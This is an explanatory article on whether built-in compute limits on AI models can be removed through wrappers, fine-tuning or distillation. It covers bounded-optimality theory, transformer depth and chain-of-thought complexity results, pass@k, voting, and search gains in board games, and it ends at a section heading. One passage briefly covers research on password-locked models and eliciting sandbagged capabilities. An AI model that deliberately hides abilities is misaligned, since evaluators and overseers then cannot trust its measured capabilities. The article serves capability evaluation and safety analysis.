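# Removing built-in compute limits through fine-tuning, scaffolding or distillation

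## Built-in compute limits and the three ways to remove them

A built-in compute limit is a bound, set by an AI system's design or training, on how much computation the system spends on a single answer. A language model with a fixed number of layers has such a limit, as does a model that has learned to keep its reasoning short. People sometimes argue that a system is safe because a limit of this kind makes it unable to do some dangerous thing (an inability argument). That argument holds only if outsiders cannot lift the limit. They can try to do so by writing code that calls the model many times, training the model further, or using its outputs to train a different model.

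In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) to think about any one query. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, judged this too few for a typical International Mathematical Olympiad problem, and found that the model used nearly all of them on almost every first attempt. They left the model unchanged and wrote a program that prompts it for a solution, then prompts it again to improve that solution, with a fresh allowance of thinking tokens. The program then prompts the model for a list of errors, sends the list back for repair, and repeats the checking and repair. It accepts a solution only after five checks find no errors. With this program, Gemini solved five of that year's six problems. In a separate evaluation by the group MathArena, the same model wrote 32 solutions to each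 problem, picked the most promising one, and scored 31.6%.

Those 32 attempts could already have used about a million thinking tokens per problem, so extra calls alone probably don't explain the gap. It seems to matter that each call received the previous call's text and that something checked the work. The two scores don't reflect equal compute, since Huang and Yang ran their whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution. Still, the case shows that a cap on one answer does little to restrain a determined user, who could call the model a thousand times without exceeding it.

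### Best for which machine?

The theory behind such limits is older than language models. Horvitz, in *Bounded optimality*, traces the term's central idea to his own 1987 paper: a designer should maximize the expected utility of a reasoning system given its hardware and the mix of problems it will meet. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this into a formal definition with four ingredients:

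- a machine *M*, which can run only the programs in some finite set *L<sub>M</sub>*;
- a set **E** of environments, each with a probability *p(E)*;
- a utility function *U*, which scores the whole history of what happens in an environment;
- a program *l*, whose behaviour on *M* includes any delay while it computes.

The value of a program is its expected utility when it runs on that machine:

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E))$$

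Here Agent(*l*, *M*) is the behaviour that the program produces on the machine, and "effects" is the history that follows from it. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The older ideal of perfect rationality picks the best of all possible behaviours, including ones that no program could produce in time. Russell and Subramanian illustrate how this differs from bounded optimality with chess on a personal computer. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time long before then. The bounded-optimal chess program is the one that wins the most points under tournament rules on that computer.

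In this definition, *M* affects both the set of candidate programs and the score each one gets, so changing the machine can change the best program. Three decision rules from their paper illustrate this. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. Russell and Subramanian prove that under a fixed, known deadline, the best program of this simple type is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. With a deadline of 4 seconds, that is the 0.2 rule. On a machine twice as fast, the run times fall to 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, so all three rules meet the deadline and the best program is the 0.7 rule. The old program still scores 0.2 on the new machine, finishing after one second and leaving the other three unused.

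So a program's score under a tight budget is weak evidence about what a different program could do with a larger budget. More time may not help a program that has no way to use it, although one construction in the same paper gets around this by chaining programs with doubling deadlines. Trained neural networks are not bounded-optimal in the strict sense, because training finds a good program without proving that it is the best. But the pressure is similar, since developers who train a model under a small budget are selecting for whatever works under that budget.

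### Where a limit can sit

**Network depth.** A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, it goes through a fixed number of layers in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth as the longest chain of simple operations where each needs the result of the one before. Operations that run in parallel don't add to it. For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens of text and internal vectors of width *D*, this depth grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so it depends mainly on the number of layers. The paper's upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model examined to 11,662 for the largest.

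Depth has not grown much. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different count and finds no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth comes from the architecture, so anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) copies its depth too. Prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and loops that pass text from call to call do not change it. The exception is a looped model, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times. Its depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, and in some designs that number can vary from one use to the next.

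**Learned reasoning length.** A transformer can still carry out long sequences of steps by writing them down. Its chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer, and each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it runs rather than during training, and a longer chain of thought is the most common way to increase it.

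How much a model writes depends partly on its training. A length limit learned in training is stored in the weights, so raising the token allowance does not remove it. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems, cutting off every answer at about 4,000 tokens. When later allowed 64,000 tokens, the model wrote about 5,000 on average on competition problems, compared with about 27,000 for the original model. Making it continue past its natural stopping point did not raise its accuracy on those problems at the larger allowance.

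The **context window** is the most text a model can work with at once, counting the prompt, the reasoning and the answer together. OpenAI warns developers that hidden reasoning tokens count too, and that a response that fills the window comes back incomplete, possibly before any visible text. The window's size depends partly on the weights, because a model works best at lengths similar to those in its training, and partly on the limit set by whoever serves the model. A wrapper can let the model work beyond this limit by having it summarize its progress and start again from the summary, though anything the summary leaves out may be lost.

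Companies that run models for customers also limit computation through settings outside the model. OpenAI offers effort levels that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max", along with a ceiling on the tokens in a response. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation distinguishes a hard cap, which the model never exceeds, from an effort level, which is soft guidance. The hard cap applies to each request rather than the whole task, so an agent that makes fifty requests while using tools can use up to fifty times the cap. The effort level is only partly an outside limit, because Anthropic's system writes it into the prompt and its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond.

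Strictly speaking, an operator's setting is not built in, and anyone who holds the weights can ignore it. Users can find it hard to distinguish from a learned limit, because they see the model stop early in both cases. The stopping point is one clue to which limit applies. Gemini repeatedly reached its 32,768-token ceiling, which suggests that the setting limited it, whereas Zavidnyi and colleagues' model stopped long before it ran out of room.

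### Three routes and the access they need

A wrapper, also called a scaffold, is code around an unchanged model. It might take a vote among many answers, search a tree of possible moves, or run an agent loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. A wrapper needs only the ability to send queries, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call black-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Their grey-box level adds a limited view of the model's internals, and their white-box level gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations currently have black-box access. Evaluators with only that access can test how a wrapper affects a limit, but not how further training would.

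Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, either on examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It requires access to the model's weights or a service that does the training for the customer. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organizations that had never used the service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will not be able to start new training jobs. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, can still be fine-tuned. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released one called Inkling and offered it for fine-tuning on the company's own service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

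Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The user only needs to be able to query the teacher, but must be free to train the student. Thinking Machines, for example, used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of training Inkling. To get past a compute limit, a user could run the limited teacher slowly inside a wrapper, keep the good answers, and train the student to produce similar ones directly. A single round of training then replaces the extra computation at every use. The student does not inherit the teacher's operator settings, but it has its own depth limit.

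### Suppressed and absent abilities

When one of these routes improves a model's results, the model may have gained an absent ability, which it had never acquired, or revealed a suppressed one, which it had but did not show. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. To study suppressed abilities, researchers have deliberately built models that have them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses such models to measure how well fine-tuning brings out their hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that reference-grafting did as well as fine-tuning across eleven locked models, though recovery of the hidden abilities was fragile on a general reasoning model.

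Whether an ability counts as concealed or erased depends on the test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if a prompt or password brings it back without further training, and as erased otherwise. It accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some of what it counts as erased. Such quick recovery suggests that part of the ability was still there, whereas an ability that takes as much training to produce as it would in a fresh model was probably absent.

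A model might be unable to do a forty-step calculation in one forward pass and yet do it reliably when it can write out each step. Whether it has the ability depends on the compute budget, much as the best program in Russell and Subramanian's definition depends on the machine. A statement that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete without the budget and the kind of access that the tester allowed.

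### Counting repeated attempts

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model solves a certain problem once in 500 attempts on average, its chance of success per call, *p*, is 0.002. A single call will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success rises to about 2% with ten calls, 18% with a hundred and 86% with a thousand. A second model with *p* equal to zero will fail however many times it is called, but one call to each model would almost certainly show no difference between them.

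In practice nobody knows *p* in advance, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, correct for this by drawing a larger number *n* of samples, counting the *c* correct ones, and working out how often a random group of *k* would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

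*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this estimate assumes independent draws from the model. An agent loop breaks that assumption because each call reads the output of the previous one. Pass@k also counts a success whenever any of the sampled answers is correct, but a user has to find the correct answer to benefit from it. Without some kind of checker, the user may have no good way to choose among a thousand answers. Software tests can do this for code, and Huang and Yang relied on the model's own error reports.

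### A claim that experiments can test

The question of whether outsiders can remove a compute limit becomes testable when it is narrowed to which route lifts a given limit, how far, and with how many calls or how much training. An experimenter needs a model whose limit is in a known place and a set of tasks that it fails because of that limit. The experimenter applies one route and measures the model's score at several amounts of calls or training. If the score keeps climbing toward that of a comparable model without the limit, the route works. If it levels off well below that, the limit has held against that route at that level of effort, though another route might still succeed. For the model that solves its problem once in 500 attempts, a wrapper with a reliable checker would raise the success rate from 0.2% to about 86%, using a thousand calls and only query access.

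## What theory proves about running a bounded program in a loop

A contract algorithm is a program that must be given its deadline before it starts. For example, a route planner given ten seconds may have a good route at the tenth second and nothing usable at the ninth. An interruptible algorithm can return its best answer so far at any moment. In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) used a simple loop to turn contract algorithms into interruptible ones.

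The loop runs the program with a budget of 1 unit of time, then 2, then 4, then 8, and keeps the answer from the last run that finished. The run with budget 2<sup>*i*</sup> ends at time

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^i = 2^{i+1} - 1$$

and the next run ends at time 2<sup>*i*+2</sup> − 1. Anyone who interrupts between those two moments gets the answer of a run with budget 2<sup>*i*</sup>, after waiting less than four times that long. At time 30, for example, the 8-unit run is the last to have finished, because the 16-unit run needs until time 31. The loop has then used 3.75 times the computation of a single 8-unit run. One unit later the 16-unit answer arrives, and the overhead drops to just under 2.

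The worst case of this overhead is the acceleration ratio. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) defines it, for a schedule *X*, as

$$\text{acc}(X) = \sup_T \frac{T}{\ell(X, T)}$$

where ℓ(*X*, *T*) is the length of the longest run that has finished by time *T*. No schedule does better than 4. A short calculation shows why doubling is the right pace: if each budget is *r* times the one before, the ratio comes to *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4.5 for *r* = 1.5, 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 again for *r* = 3. Slower growth wastes time on runs that later ones replace, while faster growth leaves a longer unfinished run at the moment of interruption. Under mild assumptions only doubling schedules reach 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025). The guarantee does require that nobody interrupts before the first run ends,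 when the loop has no answer at all.

### Near-optimal under any deadline

Russell and Subramanian used the same loop to build programs that come close to the best possible whatever the deadline turns out to be. Strict bounded optimality was too demanding for this, so they defined a looser version. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is some constant *k* such that, for every rival program *l′* and all sufficiently complex environments,

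$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster, and *V\** is the lowest value a program gets across environments of complexity *n*. The program needs only a fixed speed-up to match every competitor on hard enough problems.

Their universal program takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and runs them in order. With the three decision rules from the previous section (quality 0.2 in 2 seconds, 0.5 in 5 seconds, 0.7 in 7 seconds), it runs an empty program, the 0.2 rule twice, and then the 0.7 rule. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first ten seconds. A program designed for that case runs the 0.2 rule and then the 0.5 rule, so its answers arrive after 2 and 7 seconds. On a machine four times faster, the universal program has its 0.2 answer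 after half a second and its 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds, so at any deadline its answer is at least as good as the designed program's.

Russell and Subramanian express the factor of four as machine speed because the programs they study set their own running time, trading time against the quality of the answer, so a designer cannot just let them run four times longer. Extra time may also be unavailable. In their main example, a mail-sorting machine, letters keep arriving whether or not the program has finished. A loop around a slow program therefore helps most on tasks that can wait, while other tasks need faster hardware to get the additional computation. The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If each second of computation lowers the value of the result, the designer must supply a target quality at which to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the loop can run until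 the signal arrives.

The doubling loop removes the need to know the deadline, but it doesn't improve the programs inside it. In the three-rule example, the answer never gets better than 0.7 however long the loop runs, because the set contains no better rule. The loop also wouldn't help a language model that stops reasoning at the same point however many tokens it is allowed. Each run starts from scratch. Loops that carry text from one run to the next can do more, and the theory of transformers makes this precise.

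### What one forward pass can compute

Consider the task of working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of *n* shuffles. Following the shuffles one at a time takes *n* steps. A parallel computer could merge the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once, halving the list in each round. A thousand shuffles then take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with *n*, whereas a transformer has the same number of layers for every input.

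Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates with any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a forward pass fits inside this class. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in the text, amounts to a weighted average, which MAJORITY gates can compute in a few layers. Each transformer layer therefore corresponds to a few layers of gates, and a fixed number of transformer layers gives a circuit of constant depth. The circuit can be very wide, so a forward pass can count, add and compare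 across a long text, but it cannot take more steps in sequence as the text gets longer.

The result depends on numerical precision. Proofs usually assume that the number of bits in each internal number grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to represent a position in the text. If the number of bits stays constant, the model falls into a smaller class, AC<sup>0</sup>, which has no MAJORITY gates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for arithmetic that rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. Circuits in AC<sup>0</sup> provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

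The claim that transformers with logarithmic precision cannot follow the cups rests on a conjecture. Theorists believe TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve, but as of August 2026 they had not even ruled out that TC<sup>0</sup> equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) likewise lists the separation of polynomial-depth from constant-depth threshold circuits, which are built from MAJORITY gates, as unknown. Conjectures in this field are sometimes disproved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some search problems are, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported that week in *Computational Complexity*. That result leaves the TC<sup>0</sup> question open, but it is a reason not to treat the limit on a forward pass as a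 theorem.

Even if the conjecture holds, it only describes what happens as inputs grow without bound. Twenty rounds of merging would handle a million shuffles, and large models have more than twenty layers. The theory does not establish the input length at which a particular network starts to fail.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought gets around the depth limit because each written token becomes input to later passes. Li and colleagues show this with a construction in which every token is the output of one gate. For a circuit that computes "input 2 AND NOT input 1", where input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the transformer first writes 1, the output of the NOT gate. On the next pass, attention retrieves that 1 along with input 2, and the transformer writes 1, the output of the AND gate. Each pass computes only one gate, however deep the circuit is. With *T* written tokens, a transformer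 of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit of about *T* gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, do the same for Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine. The transformer doesn't store the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the past moves, looks for the last time the machine was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote there. For *t*(*n*) written steps on an input of length *n*, they prove

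$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

TIME(*t*(*n*)) contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in about *t*(*n*) steps, and CoT(*t*(*n*)) contains those that some transformer solves with that many written tokens. The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and the square on the right reflects the cost of attention, since each new token can attend to all the earlier ones. If *t* may be any polynomial, both sides become P. Merrill and Sabharwal recount that Feng and colleagues (2023) had already shown that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one.

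The number of steps matters a good deal. These are the main results, as Kolaitis and Sengupta collect them, with *n* for the input length:

| Written steps | Bits of precision | What transformers of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | Only problems in AC<sup>0</sup> |
| None | About log *n* | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | About log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
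| About *n* | About log *n* | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | About log *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A handful of extra tokens therefore adds little, while one token per input symbol is enough for the cups. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that, for any reasonable number of steps *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε > 0, transformers with *r*(*n*)<sup>1+ε</sup> steps can solve problems that transformers with *r*(*n*) steps cannot. For example, going from *n* steps to *n*<sup>1.1</sup> makes new problems solvable. The proof supposes that the extra steps add nothing, then pads inputs with blank symbols to extend that equality to ever larger step counts, until it contradicts a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they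 have more time. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, so in this model a cap on written steps does limit which problems a transformer can solve, and raising the cap far enough lets it solve more.

The constructions make some idealized assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation uses "saturated" attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, while real models use softmax, which is smoother. The simulation also needs a slightly generalized form of the normalization between layers, and no position can attend to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits do not depend on these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can also simulate any Turing machine if their chain of thought has no length limit, so the choice of attention is probably not the constructions' main weakness.

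The context window may be a bigger difference between the proofs and real models. In the proofs, every token can attend to all earlier tokens, whereas real windows have a fixed size. A wrapper that stores text outside the model and retrieves it when needed could make up for this, and Merrill and Sabharwal mention earlier simulations that gave the transformer an external memory. They also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be intractable in practice.

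Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers from scratch on four tasks, including composing shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy on the shuffles was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. A chain of thought might help only because it gives the model more information during training, so they also trained models to predict the intermediate results without writing them out. Those models didn't solve the task well either, but even shallow networks solved it well when they wrote out the steps. On another task, repeated squaring, one layer was enough with written steps.

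### When steps can fail

Unlike a simulated Turing machine, a language model makes mistakes, and the longer the loop runs, the more likely a mistake becomes. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and one wrong step ruins the result, then a chain of *m* steps succeeds with probability *p<sup>m</sup>*. At 99% per step, a 100-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

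Voting can repair much of this. Suppose the wrapper runs each step three times and keeps the majority answer. The step now fails only if at least two of the runs are wrong, so its chance of success is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p)$$

For *p* = 0.99 this is 0.9997. A hundred such steps succeed about 97% of the time, for three times the number of calls. Longer chains need more votes, but not many more. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 74% of the time with three votes per step and 99% with five. With nine, a chain of a million steps would succeed about 99% of the time. Researchers have run language models on a task of that length, and the experiment is discussed with the evidence on wrappers.

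All of this depends on the errors being independent. Three runs of the same model share their weights and usually their prompt, so if one run gets a step wrong, the others may well get it wrong too. To see how much this matters, we can keep the error rate at 1% per step but assume that some of those errors are shared by every run and the rest are independent.

| Share of errors common to all runs | 100 steps, three votes each | 100 steps, unlimited votes |
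|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| One tenth | 88% | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

When half the errors are shared, moving from three votes to a million gains only about half a percentage point. A different prompt, a different model, or a checker that doesn't fail on the same cases might help, because it could break the correlation. Voting lowers accuracy on any step that the model gets right less than half the time. For example, a majority of three lowers a 40% chance of success to about 35%.

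The calculation can also be too pessimistic because it assumes every error is fatal. A loop that detects a mistake can fix it, as Huang and Yang's program did with its rounds of checking and repair. The calculation does show that a modest difference in single-step reliability, or in how errors cluster, can determine whether a long loop works at all.

### Which weights the proofs are about

According to the theorems on chain of thought, *some* setting of the weights makes the loop work. In their proof, Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights by hand so that the network simulates a given machine. Li and colleagues use an even looser definition, which allows different weights for each input length. A user who puts a wrapper around an existing model has one set of weights, trained for other purposes, and these proofs don't guarantee that the model can carry out the required step even once. Li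 and colleagues' experiments worked because they trained each network on chains of thought designed for the task.

The limits on a single forward pass, by contrast, hold for every setting of the weights. Fine-tuning therefore cannot take a fixed-depth transformer out of TC<sup>0</sup> if it must answer without writing intermediate steps. When a model can write such steps, the theory shows only that a suitable model exists. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

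Further training might move a model toward weights that make the loop work, though the proofs don't show that training would find them. Training can also move a model away from such weights. The Qwen model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a token cap kept all its layers but learned to stop writing early.

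## Board games: adding search to a fixed network

A chess or Go program can run its neural network once and play the move with the highest probability, or it can run the same network thousands of times on positions that might arise later before choosing a move. The weights are identical, so any difference in strength comes from the search. This makes board games an unusually clean test of whether a wrapper can lift a limit on computation per answer.

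### How the search works

Most of the networks in these experiments take a board position and return two things: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible futures, with the current position at the root. Each visit (also called a simulation) goes through four steps:

1. Starting at the root, follow the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on, until the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
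2. Run the network once on that position and add it to the tree.
3. Store the policy there, to guide later visits that pass through.
4. Carry the value back up the line, updating the average result and visit count of every move on it. The sign flips at each level, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

When the visits run out, the program plays the move that received the most. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the score that decides where each visit goes:

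$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

*Q(a)* is the average result of move *a* so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P(a)* is the network's probability for the move, *n(a)* counts the visits to the move, *N* counts the visits to the position, and *c* is a constant, set to 1.5 during Braun's training. The first term favours moves with good average results. The second favours moves that have a high network probability but few visits, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

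Suppose the network gives probability 0.7 to a move that wins a pawn and 0.2 to a quieter one. After 100 visits, the pawn capture has had 80 visits with an average value of 0.3, and the quiet move has had 15 with an average of 0.1. Their scores are 0.43 and 0.29, so the program visits the capture next. If it then finds a dangerous reply and the capture's average falls to −0.1, the capture's score drops to about 0.03 and the program starts visiting the quiet move instead. It may end up playing a move that the network alone would not have chosen.

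The network's depth is fixed, but the search stores the results of earlier forward passes in a tree and uses them to choose the next position to evaluate, so it can run for as many sequential steps as the user allows. The search is also interruptible in Russell and Zilberstein's sense, because the program can stop after any visit and play the move currently ranked highest.

### Reading an Elo rating

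Game researchers measure strength on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If a player scores a fraction *s* of the points against an opponent, counting a draw as half, the gap is

$$400 \log_{10} \frac{s}{1 - s}$$

On the Elo scale, a player who scores 75% against an opponent is about 190 points stronger. The scale has no natural zero, and a player's rating depends on who else is in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged programs moved significantly when the set of opponents changed. So ratings from different papers are not comparable, though gaps within one tournament are informative.

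### The same network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero was a Go program from DeepMind that learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 for the raw network, which played its most probable move with no search. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the gap comes from results against programs of intermediate strength.

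The raw network was rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the search-based program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the same network was rated above AlphaGo Master (4,858), which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A tester who ran the network only without search would have badly underestimated what it could do.

The gap is smaller in chess, at least with a modest search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, each in three versions:

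| Engine | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The value-only player already looks one move ahead. It runs the network on the position after each legal move, roughly 30 in all, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Going from the policy alone to 400 simulations added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. AlphaZero's success on 10,000 chess puzzles rose from 56.1% to 95.6%. Ruoss and colleagues caution that comparisons between engines come with many caveats because the engines differ in their training and inputs, but these caveats matter less when an engine is compared with itself.

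All of these networks were trained using search, so they might be unusually well suited to it. Ota and colleagues, by contrast, trained a network for 9×9 Go without any search, then added an off-the-shelf tree search written for a different training method. Their only adaptation was to compute the position's value from the network's estimates for individual moves. The win rate against a fixed opponent rose as they increased the search from 0 to 800 simulations. With 2,000 simulations per move, the program won 81% of its games against Pachi, a fairly strong Go engine. It seems that an outsider can substantially improve a network's play by adding search, even if the developer never planned for it.

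### Strength against number of visits

Braun's September 2026 experiments show how the gain grows. In one, a frozen chess network played the same opponent using five different search budgets. The last column gives the Elo gap for each score, calculated with the formula above.

| Visits per move | Score | Elo relative to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.318 | −133 |
| 400 | 0.537 | +26 |
| 600 | 0.580 | +56 |
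| 1,000 | 0.662 | +117 |
| 1,600 | 0.748 | +189 |

Braun fits a trend of about 81 Elo per doubling of visits over the middle and deep parts of the range, where the measurements are more reliable. At that rate, a player with twice the visits scores about 61% against the same player without the increase. Individual steps are noisy, so the 159-point jump between 200 and 400 visits is probably not evidence of anything special about that range.

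Braun also tested the project's final network over a much wider range. The network has 6.32 million parameters and took 2.5 days to train on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. Its ratings come from 100-game matches against the chess engine Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
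| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

During training, the program never used more than 600 visits per move. The network's play kept improving at more than 160 times that budget, so the amount of search in training did not limit how much was useful later. The returns diminished, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. The set-up may explain part of the slowdown, because Braun ran the two largest budgets with 4 and 16 visits in progress at once.

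Parallel visits are faster but less useful, since each one starts without the results of the others. Running 16 at once instead of one at a time lowered the score by about 45 points at 1,000 searches per move and by about 235 points at 100. The benefit of extra forward passes therefore depends on how well each can build on earlier ones.

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, found the same pattern in Hex, a game where two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. With six frozen networks, they compared tree search to a simpler method that samples moves from the network's unchanged policy after the first move of each line. At 800 iterations per move, the simpler method added between 96 and 354 Elo to the raw network, while tree search added between 123 and 481. Tree search also gained more as iterations grew from 200 to 1,600.

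The rule for choosing visits also matters. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compared several search rules on the same set of networks in 9×9 Go and chess, and found that the standard rule, the one in the formula above, was the weakest in almost every setting. A result with one search rule is therefore a lower bound on what the weights can do, since someone may later find a better rule.

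### How far search can replace a better network

If search can make up for weak training, a developer cannot limit a system's strength just by training it less. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search it takes to replace a given amount of training in Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using a search of 64 nodes (positions in the search tree) and saving copies at many points in training. Jones then tested a selection from the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

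For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could reach the same rating with about 15 times less compute at test time. Conversely, a network with a tenth of the training compute needs about 15 times as much search to keep up, and one with a hundredth needs about 225 times as much. Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could so easily replace the other, and suggests this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. The trade can be attractive to an outsider because the extra search requires no training and uses compute only on the moves that matter.

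Each saved network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, eventually levelling off. The game itself may explain some of this levelling off, since no search can improve on perfect play, and programs can already play 9×9 Hex perfectly.

Other evidence suggests that a weak network limits the search. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared a small and a large network for NoGo, a variant of Go in which captures are illegal. The small network used an eighth as much compute per pass, so it got eight times as many visits for the same total compute. Its best rating was 323, against 472 for the large one. A search that combined the two networks reached 527, which shows that a wrapper can also use several models at once.

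Braun's project included a compact network with about 470,000 parameters, less than a thirteenth as many as the full model. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2,873 points, roughly level with the full model at 1,000 searches, so a hundredfold increase in search about made up for the smaller network. At the largest budget tested, the full model was still 378 points ahead.

### Training on the searched moves

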